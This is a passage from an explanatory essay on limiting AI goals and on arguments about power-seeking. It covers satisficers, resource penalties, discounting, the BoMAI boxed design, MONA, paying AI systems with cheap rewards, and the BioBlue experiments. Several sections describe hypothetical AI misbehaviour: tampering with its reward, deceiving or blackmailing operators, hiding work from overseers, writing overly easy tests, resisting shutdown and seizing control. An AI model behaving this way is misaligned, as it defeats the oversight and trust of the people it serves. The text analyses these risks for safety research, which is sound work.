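Sally runs into trouble because she applies her threshold again at every step. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss and kept to it, she could plan to refuse the nine clips and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser already. That is true of Sally because only the best strategy reaches her threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she could accept the nine clips without rewriting anything.

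Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is often acceptable to a satisficer, but so are many other plans. His claim that satisficers "want" to become maximisers also requires self-modification to be easier than the job itself. That is surely false for a system that has to buy ten paperclips, but it might be true for one that has to cure a disease. Some commenters thought the real problem was that the definition doesn't specify how a satisficer chooses among acceptable plans. One added that a satisficer could cause trouble without modifying itself, by building a maximising helper that kept working after the satisficer's goal was met. Researchers have tried to make the choice among plans safer with quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of a trusted range of plans, and aspiration-based agents, which aim at a target level.

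The discussion also showed two ways to tell a system that nine paperclips are enough. One is to set a threshold and accept any plan that produces at least nine on average. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ clips passes because its average is ten, though it will almost certainly produce none. The other is to cap the score at nine and maximise the average capped score. The gamble is then practically worthless, so the system makes nine clips in the ordinary way, plus spares to be more certain of having nine. A cap therefore discourages long shots but encourages the pursuit of certainty, while a threshold does neither.

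Requiring a satisficer to *stay* satisfied makes things worse. Armstrong pointed out that if its expected utility must never fall below the threshold again, the system will blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold, because it will then never receive evidence that would lower its expected utility.

A commenter made a more hopeful suggestion, which was to give the satisficer many thresholds at once. The commenter argued that a plan has to be fairly normal to meet hundreds of requirements about things people care about, since a plan that ruined something the designer forgot would probably also spoil something on the list. Armstrong replied that this still amounts to a single requirement, because the designer can score each plan by whichever goal does worst against its threshold. He is right mathematically, but his reply doesn't address why such a plan would be fairly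 normal. The commenter's argument is probably the best one for thresholds in the exchange, though nobody there tested it.

### A price on resources

Mickey could instead penalize the broom for working. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and is 90% sure that the cauldron is full. Each hour of checking removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt and lowers the broom's utility by 0.0005.

| Hour of checking | Confidence afterwards | Gain | Price | Worth doing? |
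|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 0.09 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Second | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Third | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Fourth | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | No |

The broom stops after three hours because the penalty for a fourth would outweigh the gain. The penalty doesn't have to be exact. If Mickey set it ten times too low, the broom would work for only one more hour.

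This works so well because each hour removes most of the remaining doubt. Suppose instead that the danger is theft, and the chance of losing the water is 10% divided by the number of guards. With a penalty of 0.0005 per guard, the broom posts 14 guards. With a hundredth of that penalty it posts 141, and with a ten-billionth of the original penalty it posts about 1.4 million. The broom still stops adding guards eventually, but a mistake in setting the penalty can now change their number enormously.

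The effect of a penalty also depends on who measures it and what they count. If Mickey penalizes the broom only for the time it uses, the penalty for taking water from the neighbour's well covers a short walk but not the neighbour's lack of water that summer. Opening a sluice gate upstream might flood the whole valley but take only one second, for a penalty of about 0.00000014. If opening the gate raised the chance of a full cauldron by even one in a million, the gain would outweigh the penalty.

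If the broom reports its own hours, it can reduce its penalty by leaving some out. If Mickey measures them himself, it gains by hiding work from him whenever hiding it loses less than the penalty would. A water meter that the broom can't reach would solve this problem only for water. Mickey could penalize damage instead of work, but that would be a penalty on side effects, and he would have to decide what counts as damage.

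### Discounting and deadlines

Another way to limit a goal is to make later success count for less. Suppose the broom scores 1 for each day the cauldron is full, but that score is multiplied by 0.99 for every day into the future it comes. A full cauldron is then worth about 0.37 in 100 days and about 0.00004 in 1,000 days.

This is a strong limit when the near future competes with the distant future. All the days from the thousandth onwards are together worth only 0.0043 of today, so the broom would give up at most about six minutes of a full cauldron today to secure them. But the thousandth day's weight of 0.00004 is still more than 40,000 times the weight of the stone in the accounting system's utility function. Once the broom has done all it can for the near future, the distant future can determine how it uses the remaining resources.

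For an open-ended goal, growth can exceed the discount. Suppose a paperclip maker can build machinery that copies itself and grows by 2% a day. After 1,000 days it has about 400 million times as much machinery as it started with. Even after the discount, the clips it could then make are worth about 17,000 times as much as those it could make today, so it builds the machinery first. Making clips right away is better only if the machinery grows by less than about 1% a day.

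Discounting also makes a system hurry. Each day of delay reduces the value of everything that comes later by 1%, so the system has a reason to skip precautions that take time, such as asking permission.

If the broom has a hard deadline, and all that matters is whether the cauldron is full at five o'clock, it has no reason to guard the cauldron overnight or follow a plan that takes ten years to work. But it would still open the sluice gate at half past four if that helped, and the valley would stay flooded after five. The broom has no preference about anything that happens after the deadline, so it has no reason to close the gate. Any helpers it made that afternoon may also carry on, unless they have the same deadline.

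A deadline therefore helps less the faster a system can advance its goal through a large intervention. A system with access to a sluice gate or a stock exchange may be able to do this in an afternoon.

### A deadline and a locked room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a deadline with a physical barrier, so that nothing the system does outside the barrier can increase its reward before the deadline. The design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), learns from rewards and is "myopic" because it tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode.

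An episode starts when a human operator enters a sealed room with the computer and the door locks. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The episode also has a time limit. By the time BoMAI's words can affect anything outside, all the rewards it is maximising are already fixed. An ordinary reward-maximising system might have an incentive to take over the world so that nobody could interfere with its rewards, but a takeover would come too late to increase BoMAI's.

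BoMAI has to learn how its world works, though, and might get it wrong. It considers many possible models of the world and acts on the most probable one. During some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, and this happens less often as BoMAI has less to learn from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the models it considers include the true one and its guesses about how the mentor behaves include the right one. This assumption makes the design impossible to run, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

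The dangerous mistake BoMAI could make is about what counts as a reward. It might model its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would later change the stored number. Both models of the reward fit everything BoMAI has seen as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

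Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing 20 extra cells cuts a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which outside events affect the reward should need more memory because it has to keep track of those events during the episode, whereas a model in which only the room matters can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends.

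The theorem's main assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI could gain by influencing the outside world needs more memory than the true model. If so, designers can make the penalty severe enough that, from some episode on, BoMAI will almost certainly use only models that give it no such incentive. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument requires the room to be actually sealed.

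The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable. The guarantee also doesn't cover BoMAI's early episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in those episodes, BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends the rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

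Even if BoMAI works as designed, the operator eventually leaves with whatever it wrote. BoMAI has no reason to cause harm outside, but no reason to avoid it either, and it earns rewards for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable, because operators who discover a faulty answer can come back and ask for the best argument against the next one. That is reassuring if people check an answer before using it, but much less so if they build a reactor from it first. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten damage outside unless it gets a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

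Researchers have tried a milder form of short-sightedness on working systems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so a system can learn to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in a later one. MONA (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead rewards each step separately, partly according to how promising it looks to an overseer. The overseer considers the future, but training gives the system no reason to plan further ahead than the overseer would approve.

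The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. In another, it reviewed loan applications in two steps and could pass hidden information from the first to the second. The third was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then push more boxes than its supervisor wanted. Ordinary training produced tricks that took several steps, such as writing tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented them. But a system trained with MONA won't discover a good long plan unless the overseer can see the merit of its steps in advance. MONA also doesn't limit the effect of a single step.

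### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

All these repairs try to control what a system does to get what it wants. People could also give it what it wants, if that takes few enough resources. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI system that might be able to defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, has less reason to fight than a very powerful one, because it has to compare what it gets by cooperating with what it would get if it won and if it lost. If nobody knows how to make AI reliably safe, people could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible commitments to narrow the gap between what such systems would get from cooperation and from victory.

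Suppose the system assigns a utility of 1 to victory, 0 to defeat, and C to cooperation. Fighting then has the higher expected utility only if the chance of victory is greater than C. A 20% chance is enough if C is 0.1, but even a 98% chance is too low if people can raise C to 0.99. Victory might give a paperclip maximiser billions of galaxies, so nothing people could reasonably offer it would bring C anywhere near 1.

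Redwood Research's 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, describes how a developer might find the right reward for an AI. The developer gives the AI a real task and a choice between a guaranteed reward, such as a high training score or some money, and, say, a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it most prefers. The developer adjusts the reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options, then repeats the experiment on other tasks. In normal use, the AI gets the reward as long as nobody catches it undermining the developer's control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

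In theory, an AI whose preferences all take few resources to satisfy would then try to seize control only if its chance of success were greater than 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developer will keep satisfying them. If it is 90% confident, the threshold falls to about 0.89. The AI's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it trusts the developer, and that trust is hard to establish when the developer can control so much of what the AI believes.

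The proposal's biggest obstacle at present, according to its author, is finding out what an AI wants. In the author's informal tests of the method, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in another it declined both options. An AI might also get lazier once its payment is secure, and training it to work harder could make the payment less satisfying.

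A more serious drawback is that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences may leave only the dangerous ones. In the proposal's example, 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious. Once the easy part is satisfied, ambition drives nearly all of the AI's behaviour, though it would still be more afraid of getting caught than a purely ambitious AI. Developers would also see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to learn from. And the method can't be relied on to restrain a vastly superhuman AI, which could be nearly certain that a takeover would succeed. The main hope is that it will help with AI systems that mostly mean to help and can't yet take over, but whose desire for high scores makes their safety research sloppy.

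### Can language models keep to a target?

Everything so far concerns what an ideal system would do with a limited goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested what language models do when too much of something is as bad as too little. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that newer models have long since surpassed, and ran each one ten times on each of four tasks, with 100 steps per run.

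In the simplest task, the model had to keep one number close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down, much as a body regulates its temperature. A harder version had two such numbers, independent of each other. In a third task, the model harvested a resource that grew back, and in a fourth, it divided up to ten units per step between two goods, each with diminishing returns. The model received a reward in text after every step, and overshooting lowered the reward in the tasks with targets.

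Both models largely succeeded with one target, but with two they often did well at first and then began pushing one number far too high. In one GPT-4o mini run, the second number was already 287 above its target at step 28. The model then added 15, 20 and 25 in successive steps and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the number was nearly 11,000 above its target. In another run, it correctly added nothing for several steps to a number that was too high, then began adding 5 at a time and finished 131 over.

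The fourth task went wrong in a similar way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first good, and it finished with 1,076 of that good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still went from an even split to putting everything into the second good by step 6.

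Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this as resembling the behaviour of a runaway optimiser, and think the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity when they are confused. But the models differ from the broom, which pours too much water because that raises its expected utility. They carried on even though it lowered their reward, which a competent maximiser of the reward they received would not have done.

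They also suggest that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. A sequence like 15, 20, 25 looks very much like a pattern that a language model has continued. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta ask in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, whether the cause is limited ability, a bias from training or something else. The experiments don't settle it. The models' memory for the conversation was far from full when they went wrong, so they hadn't run out of room.

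The paper gives selected examples but no overall failure rates, and some runs went well to the end, so it can't show how common the problem is, even in these two models. It does show that a model can understand a target, keep to it for dozens of steps and then abandon it, even when the feedback at every step counts against doing so. A few lines of ordinary code that blocked any addition while the number was above its target would have prevented the run that ended near 11,000.

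## Whether capable AI must have far-reaching goals

The broom, the accounting system and the paperclip maker each rank whole futures and work towards the highest-ranked one, because the people who invented the examples gave them goals of that kind. Developers might build capable AI differently. The language models that lost track of a simple target within 100 steps hardly looked like agents that plan for the distant future. The two main arguments that more capable systems would become such agents anyway concern consistency and what it takes to do long jobs well.

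### Consistency and sure losses

Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, wastes only fuel, but a dealer could repeatedly take money from someone with circular preferences. Suppose a musician would pay £1 to swap her violin for a cello, £1 to swap the cello for a harp and £1 to swap the harp for a violin. After three trades she has her violin back and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

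*Coherence arguments* build on cases like this. As summarised in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), the argument is that a system is open to this sort of manipulation unless it behaves as an expected utility maximiser. Sufficiently advanced systems won't be open to it, so they will be expected utility maximisers and will have goals.

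The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both objected, partly because avoiding manipulation is less directly linked to maximising expected utility than simple versions of the argument assume. The musician, for instance, could look ahead, see that the three trades would leave her with the same violin and less money, and turn down the first one. Her preferences would still be circular, but the dealer would get nothing. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also doubts that optimisation will weed out every agent that isn't a maximiser, though he assumes maximisers for the sake of analysis.

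Even if the argument works, there is a more basic problem. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing only that a system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. Suppose a machine taps a table every ten seconds and does nothing else. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it taps on schedule, and 0 to every other history, the machine maximises utility perfectly, and no dealer can ever take money from it. The same method works for a machine that taps at random, or one that falls over.

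Coherence arguments depend on an extra assumption about what the agent cares about. The musician's £3 is a loss only if she wants nothing but instruments and money. If she enjoys haggling and thinks £1 is a fair price for an afternoon of it, she has done nothing foolish. So even a perfectly consistent system might have a goal that ends next Tuesday, or a goal about tapping.

### Skill at long tasks

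The argument from skill starts with what people want AI to do. They want it to deliver parcels and run companies, and few will pay for a system that only taps a table. Such jobs go wrong in ways that nobody can list beforehand, so a system that pursues a result and finds new ways to reach it will do better than one that follows a fixed script.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) builds on this. Its central hypothesis is that suitably strategic agents that plan in suitable ways will, by default, have instrumental reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which the goals themselves might get there. Developers might put them in on purpose, as with Auto-GPT, an early assistant that gave ChatGPT internet access and let it work through a task by itself. Or, if pursuing goals is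 a good way to do complex tasks, training on such tasks might produce it without anyone intending to. (Eric Drexler, another AI researcher, disagrees, and argues that advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and desirable.)

This argument is much better than the one from consistency, but it supports less than it seems to. An orthodontist plans two years of treatment for a patient's teeth. She allows for missed appointments and broken wires, and changes the plan when a tooth won't move. She works persistently towards a result for those two years, but she doesn't arrange the rest of her life around the patient's teeth, and she has no view on what should happen to them in a thousand years. Planning is a skill she uses for one purpose after another.

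Being goal-directed involves several abilities and habits, and a system can have some without the others. It might plan very well but consider only plans of an approved type. It might understand the world in detail without having any concept of itself as something that acts in it. It might pursue results, but only nearby ones. A satellite navigation system is goal-directed in a limited way, since it picks a new route when the traffic changes, but nobody expects it to look for ways to control the traffic.

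The orthodontist's restraint, however, comes from everything else she cares about and her habit of leaving work at work, not from her skill at planning. A system trained only for that skill might have nothing similar to restrain it. During the job, it would also look for ways around obstacles, and for a good enough planner these might include the person who is supposed to approve each step. Long tasks therefore give a reason to expect persistence while the task lasts, but much less reason to expect a goal that continues afterwards.

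### Preferences about conduct

Most of the examples so far involve systems with preferences about how the world turns out. People also have preferences about their own actions. For example, someone who won't read her sister's diary may have no wish to stop other people from reading diaries.

Suppose an office assistant program has to find out by Friday whether a colleague is coming to a conference. It can ask her, which works 90% of the time, or look in her private mailbox, which works 99% of the time. Getting the answer is worth 1.

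| What the system prefers | Asking | Opening the mailbox | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have the answer | 0.90 | 0.99 | Opens it |
| To have the answer, minus 0.5 for each mailbox that anyone opens without permission | 0.90 | 0.49 | Asks |
| To have the answer, minus 0.5 for each mailbox that it opens itself without permission | 0.90 | 0.49 | Asks |

An assistant would score its options the same way here whether it cared about everyone's privacy or only about its own snooping. The scores differ when somebody else misbehaves. Suppose a manager plans to go through ten mailboxes tonight, and the assistant could stop him by opening his mailbox first and finding evidence of the plan. An assistant that cares about the total number of opened mailboxes would open the manager's, because that means a loss of 0.5 instead of 5. It would also have a reason to watch everyone in the building from then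 on. An assistant that cares only about its own conduct would leave the mailbox shut, because opening it means a loss of 0.5 and leaving it shut means no loss.

A preference about conduct doesn't lead a system to take on a larger project, because the system can always satisfy it completely by not doing the thing. But a rule covers only what it describes. The assistant might ask another program to open the mailbox, unless its rule counts that as its own act. Rules of conduct can also exclude the worst methods of carrying out a large plan without making the plan smaller. A system that never lies, steals or trespasses could still buy every farm in a valley and flood it, if no rule forbade that.

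### Counting the goals that favour power

If nearly all goals lead to the same behaviour, we could predict that behaviour without knowing which goals AI will have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove something like this. Turner and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of states and a *reward function*, which gives each state a score. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They ask what optimal policies have in common when the reward function could be almost anything.

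Their main example is easier to follow with rooms instead of abstract states. A robot stands in a hall with three exits and can't come back once it has chosen one.

- One exit leads to an off switch. Once off, the robot stays off.
- The left door leads to a study and a pantry. The robot can stay in the study, but after each visit to the pantry it has to return to the study.
- The right door leads to a kitchen and a garden. The robot can stay in either, or go back and forth.

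In the long run, the robot has one option if it switches itself off. On the left it has two, which are staying in the study and alternating between the rooms. On the right it has three, because it can stay in the kitchen, stay in the garden or alternate.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. In symbols,

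POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. V(s) is the most reward it could collect from that state onward, including R(s). The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, like the broom's 0.99 a day. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The figures below are for a case where every room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the robot gives later steps almost as much weight as early ones. The power figures for the two sides are those of the study and the kitchen. The last column comes from comparing the best long-run average reward behind each exit.

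| Exit | Long-run options | Power | Share of random reward functions for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | 1 | 0.50 | about 24% |
| Left | 2 | about 0.58 | about 29% |
| Right | 3 | about 0.67 | about 47% |

But the theorem rests on a symmetry, not on random rewards. The kitchen and garden offer everything the study and pantry do, plus the option of staying in the garden. Suppose a reward function makes left better than right, such as 1 for the study and 0 for everything else. If we swap the study's reward with the kitchen's and the pantry's with the garden's, right becomes better. Each reward function that favours left can be paired in this way with a different one that favours right. So among all the shuffled versions of a reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left.

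Right also gets some extra votes, because some ways of valuing the rooms favor it both before and after the swap. Suppose the garden is worth 1, the study 0.6 and the other rooms nothing. Right is better because the robot can stay in the garden and earn 1 per step. After the swap, the pantry is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.6. Right is still better, because the robot can spend only every other step in the pantry, so going left earns an average of just 0.5 per step.

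The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose a robot maximises its average reward and can either reach and stay in any of 1,000 rooms or be off. If 1,001 different rewards are shuffled among these states, the off state has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of getting the highest. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying straight away, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

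### From most reward functions to real systems

The proof is sound, but "most" counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally, regardless of how likely designers are to use it. An alarm clock can ring at any of the day's 1,440 minutes, and at most of them its owner wouldn't want to wake up. That doesn't help predict when it will ring, because people set alarms for when they want to wake up. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some shuffled versions are likelier than others in practice. They reply that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

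More power also doesn't always make a choice more likely to be optimal. In one small world that Turner and colleagues describe, one direction leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first direction is optimal for only a third of random reward functions and a detour for the rest.

The gap between optimal policies and trained systems matters more for real AI. The theorems cover agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to less ideal cases, but they warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. A trained system may also have learned to pursue a goal other than the reward its developers used, in which case a theorem about that reward function would not describe that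 system.

Preferring more options also doesn't mean preferring all of them. The robot that chooses the right-hand door gets a kitchen and a garden. It would go on to conquer the valley only if every larger step offered it something it values without making it give up too much along the way.

### Power without knowing the goal

Tarsney looks for a more general version of the claim. His agents choose among *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their goals are random in a weak sense: every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, any utility function is possible, and no agent is indifferent to everything.

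An agent most clearly gains power when it keeps all its old options and gets a new one. For example, a commuter who swaps her bus pass for one that covers buses and trains is never worse off, and is better off for some destinations. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the wider pass than the narrower one. If the new position improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals, as extra money more or less does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take a small risk to get it.

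In real choices, gaining one option usually means losing another. Someone who goes to medical school, for example, gives up the years she could have spent at sea. Tarsney shows that in such cases, comparing only how much choice each path leaves, and not which outcomes are involved, may not predict which path an agent will take. Suppose one path fixes the chances of three outcomes at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the other lets the agent pick between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The second path offers more choice, but an agent will take it only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and an agent with random goals has a 50% chance of doing so.

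He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will do. His proof compares two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Rule one out | Triple one outcome's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
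| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to prevent its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants to make its one good outcome more likely. Neither kind of influence is simply more power than the other, so an observer has to know something about an agent's goals to predict which it will choose. The system guarding a stone is easy to please, and will look for ways to keep meteorites and geologists away from it. It would have no use for a power that only helped to create new stones.

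Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no maximiser, whatever its goal, would do better in any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of complete control. Even these agents may not seek control if they expect to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. Shulman made the same comparison between cooperation and victory. In a world with many agents, where even the strongest have rivals, the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what any of them will do.

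More power for the agent doesn't always mean less for others, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever topping he suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different things and stop deferring.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that defenders of the argument have conflated three claims: that power improves an agent's chances of achieving its goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the first two.

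Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. More money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and a little influence, but very few want to rule the world. He thinks this is only partly because they expect to fail, and that most would also find ruling the world rather unappealing.

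This is premise 4 of the argument about the stone, the claim that nothing else the system values counts against the plan enough to stop it. Thorstad describes two ways this might be true of an AI. The system might put far too little weight on some kinds of human disempowerment, as the accounting system does by giving people no weight at all. Or it might value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh any harm to people, as a paperclip maker might if it valued each clip as much as the one before. A small error in a system's values needn't have either effect. An AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much has the wrong values, but nobody need worry about it.

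Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't prove that an AI would seek it, and the theorems don't prove it either. But his comparison with people doesn't show that an AI wouldn't. He leaves the bank alone because he already has scruples, and the question is whether an AI will have anything similar.

As Tarsney reports, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts an earlier step in the argument. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are useful to many kinds of agents, but doesn't count power among them. He points out that if "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting. Tarsney's definitions largely avoid this problem because they don't mention what the agent wants, but he concedes that his simplest results are fairly elementary.

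Bales and colleagues make a criticism that applies to both sides. Gallow's negative results assume that an AI's desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and the positive results similarly count all possible reward functions. But developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will all affect which goals future systems have, so an argument about random goals is useful mainly if those influences leave the goals more or less arbitrary. Bales and colleagues think that anyone who expects this should say why.

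How much rules of conduct could help depends on the same issue. Tarsney allows that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power, like the assistant's aversion to opening mailboxes, and that no instrumental goal would then be certain to prevail. But he says that if observers know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a liking for it, so the agent could still be more likely on balance to seek power. That argument applies to an agent whose preferences are chosen at random. Developers who train a system to respect permission are deliberately trying to make the aversion more likely, and how well they succeed depends on the training.

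### What training could produce

Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of office tasks, each with a budget, and gives it a high score whenever it finishes one properly. Systems with quite different goals could earn the same high scores.

| What the system has learned to want | During training | With the task done and £10,000 left |
|---|---|---|
| To finish the assigned task within the rules | Finishes the task | Returns the money |
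| To have someone mark the task as finished | Finishes the task | Checks that nobody can change the mark |
| To have a larger budget, because good work led to larger ones | Finishes the task | Keeps the money and looks for more |

The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a system's goals are narrow or far-reaching. One reason to expect narrow goals is that the tasks are small, so a narrow goal may be all the system needs to do well. Another is that if nothing that happens after a task can change its score, training gives the system no direct reason to care about later events.

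Broad goals could still appear, because a system applies what it has learned to situations its training never covered. People evolved in small groups, and no ancestor left more children by caring about the far future, yet some people now devote their lives to effects centuries away. Developers also want systems to generalise this way, since nobody can train an AI to direct a company by running it through ten thousand complete careers. But human ambition is an unreliable guide to AI goals, because evolution gave people a fairly direct taste for status and influence, so they don't pursue power only because they have worked out that it is useful. Much of humanity's spread across the planet also came from people making a slightly better tool or walking a little farther, with no larger plan.

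There are many small examples of systems learning the wrong goal. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields, and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Thorstad gives two other examples. A system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another system, which learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, chopped as fast as it could and cut down the forest when placed in new surroundings.

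The shields and the keys were useful in training and then became goals in themselves. A system could acquire open-ended goals this way without reasoning about the value of resources. If money or computing time had been as useful throughout its training as shields were in the apple game, it might come to pursue them for their own sake. But these examples involved simple programs in toy worlds, and nothing outside its game was of use to the shield collector. They show that a system can keep pursuing something after it stops being useful, but not how far such a goal would reach in a more capable system.

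Thorstad expects the problem to shrink as systems learn from a wider range of situations. In June 2026 he wrote that no known example came close to the degree of error that the catastrophic argument needs. He also tested a thought experiment of Stuart Russell's, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he admits is far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that single aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting people. It answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. It rejected collecting keys without opening chests just as firmly.

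That is decent evidence that the model understands the instruction better than Russell's imaginary machine, and that an AI needn't take a badly worded goal literally. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, because the two small models in the target-keeping experiments also understood their targets and still sometimes abandoned them. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by admitting it. The same caution applies to Redwood Research's informal trials, in which Claude Opus 4.6 denied having preferences of its own. A more direct test would be to let a system finish its task with time and money to spare, give it no further instructions, and record what it does next.

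## Why a tool's effects stay limited, and when they do not

A route planner would do nothing with leftover time or money, because its program ends once it displays the route. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even an extremely capable AI could work like this. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought its work was valuable. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published their phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed.

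The emails were mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Karnofsky saw no reason an AGI would have to act in the world. He thought it could calculate the results of each possible course of action and show them to the user. Tallinn agreed that someone could build such a system. But he put the chance at below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first AGI would take this form, have no side effects and never help to create a different kind of AGI.

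### A program that reports and stops

Karnofsky wrote out his idea in pseudo-code, an informal notation for programs. Suppose a head teacher uses the program to shorten the lunch queue, which now takes 20 minutes.

1. The program turns her request into a utility function, in which a shorter wait scores higher.
2. It takes an action from a fixed list and uses a prediction function, together with a fixed set of data, to estimate what would happen.
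3. It scores the predicted outcome.
4. If the score is the best so far, it stores the action and the score.
5. When it reaches the end of the list, it reports the action with the best score.

The report breaks the plan into parts and shows what is likely to happen at different times and under different conditions.

| Possible action | Predicted wait |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20 minutes |
| Open a second till | 14 minutes |
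| Stagger the classes | 10 minutes |
| Close the canteen | 0 minutes |

The program recommends that the head teacher close the canteen. She realises she forgot to specify that every pupil must get a meal, adds this requirement, and runs the program again. This time it recommends staggering the classes. An agent with the same utility function and predictions would have closed the canteen after her first request.

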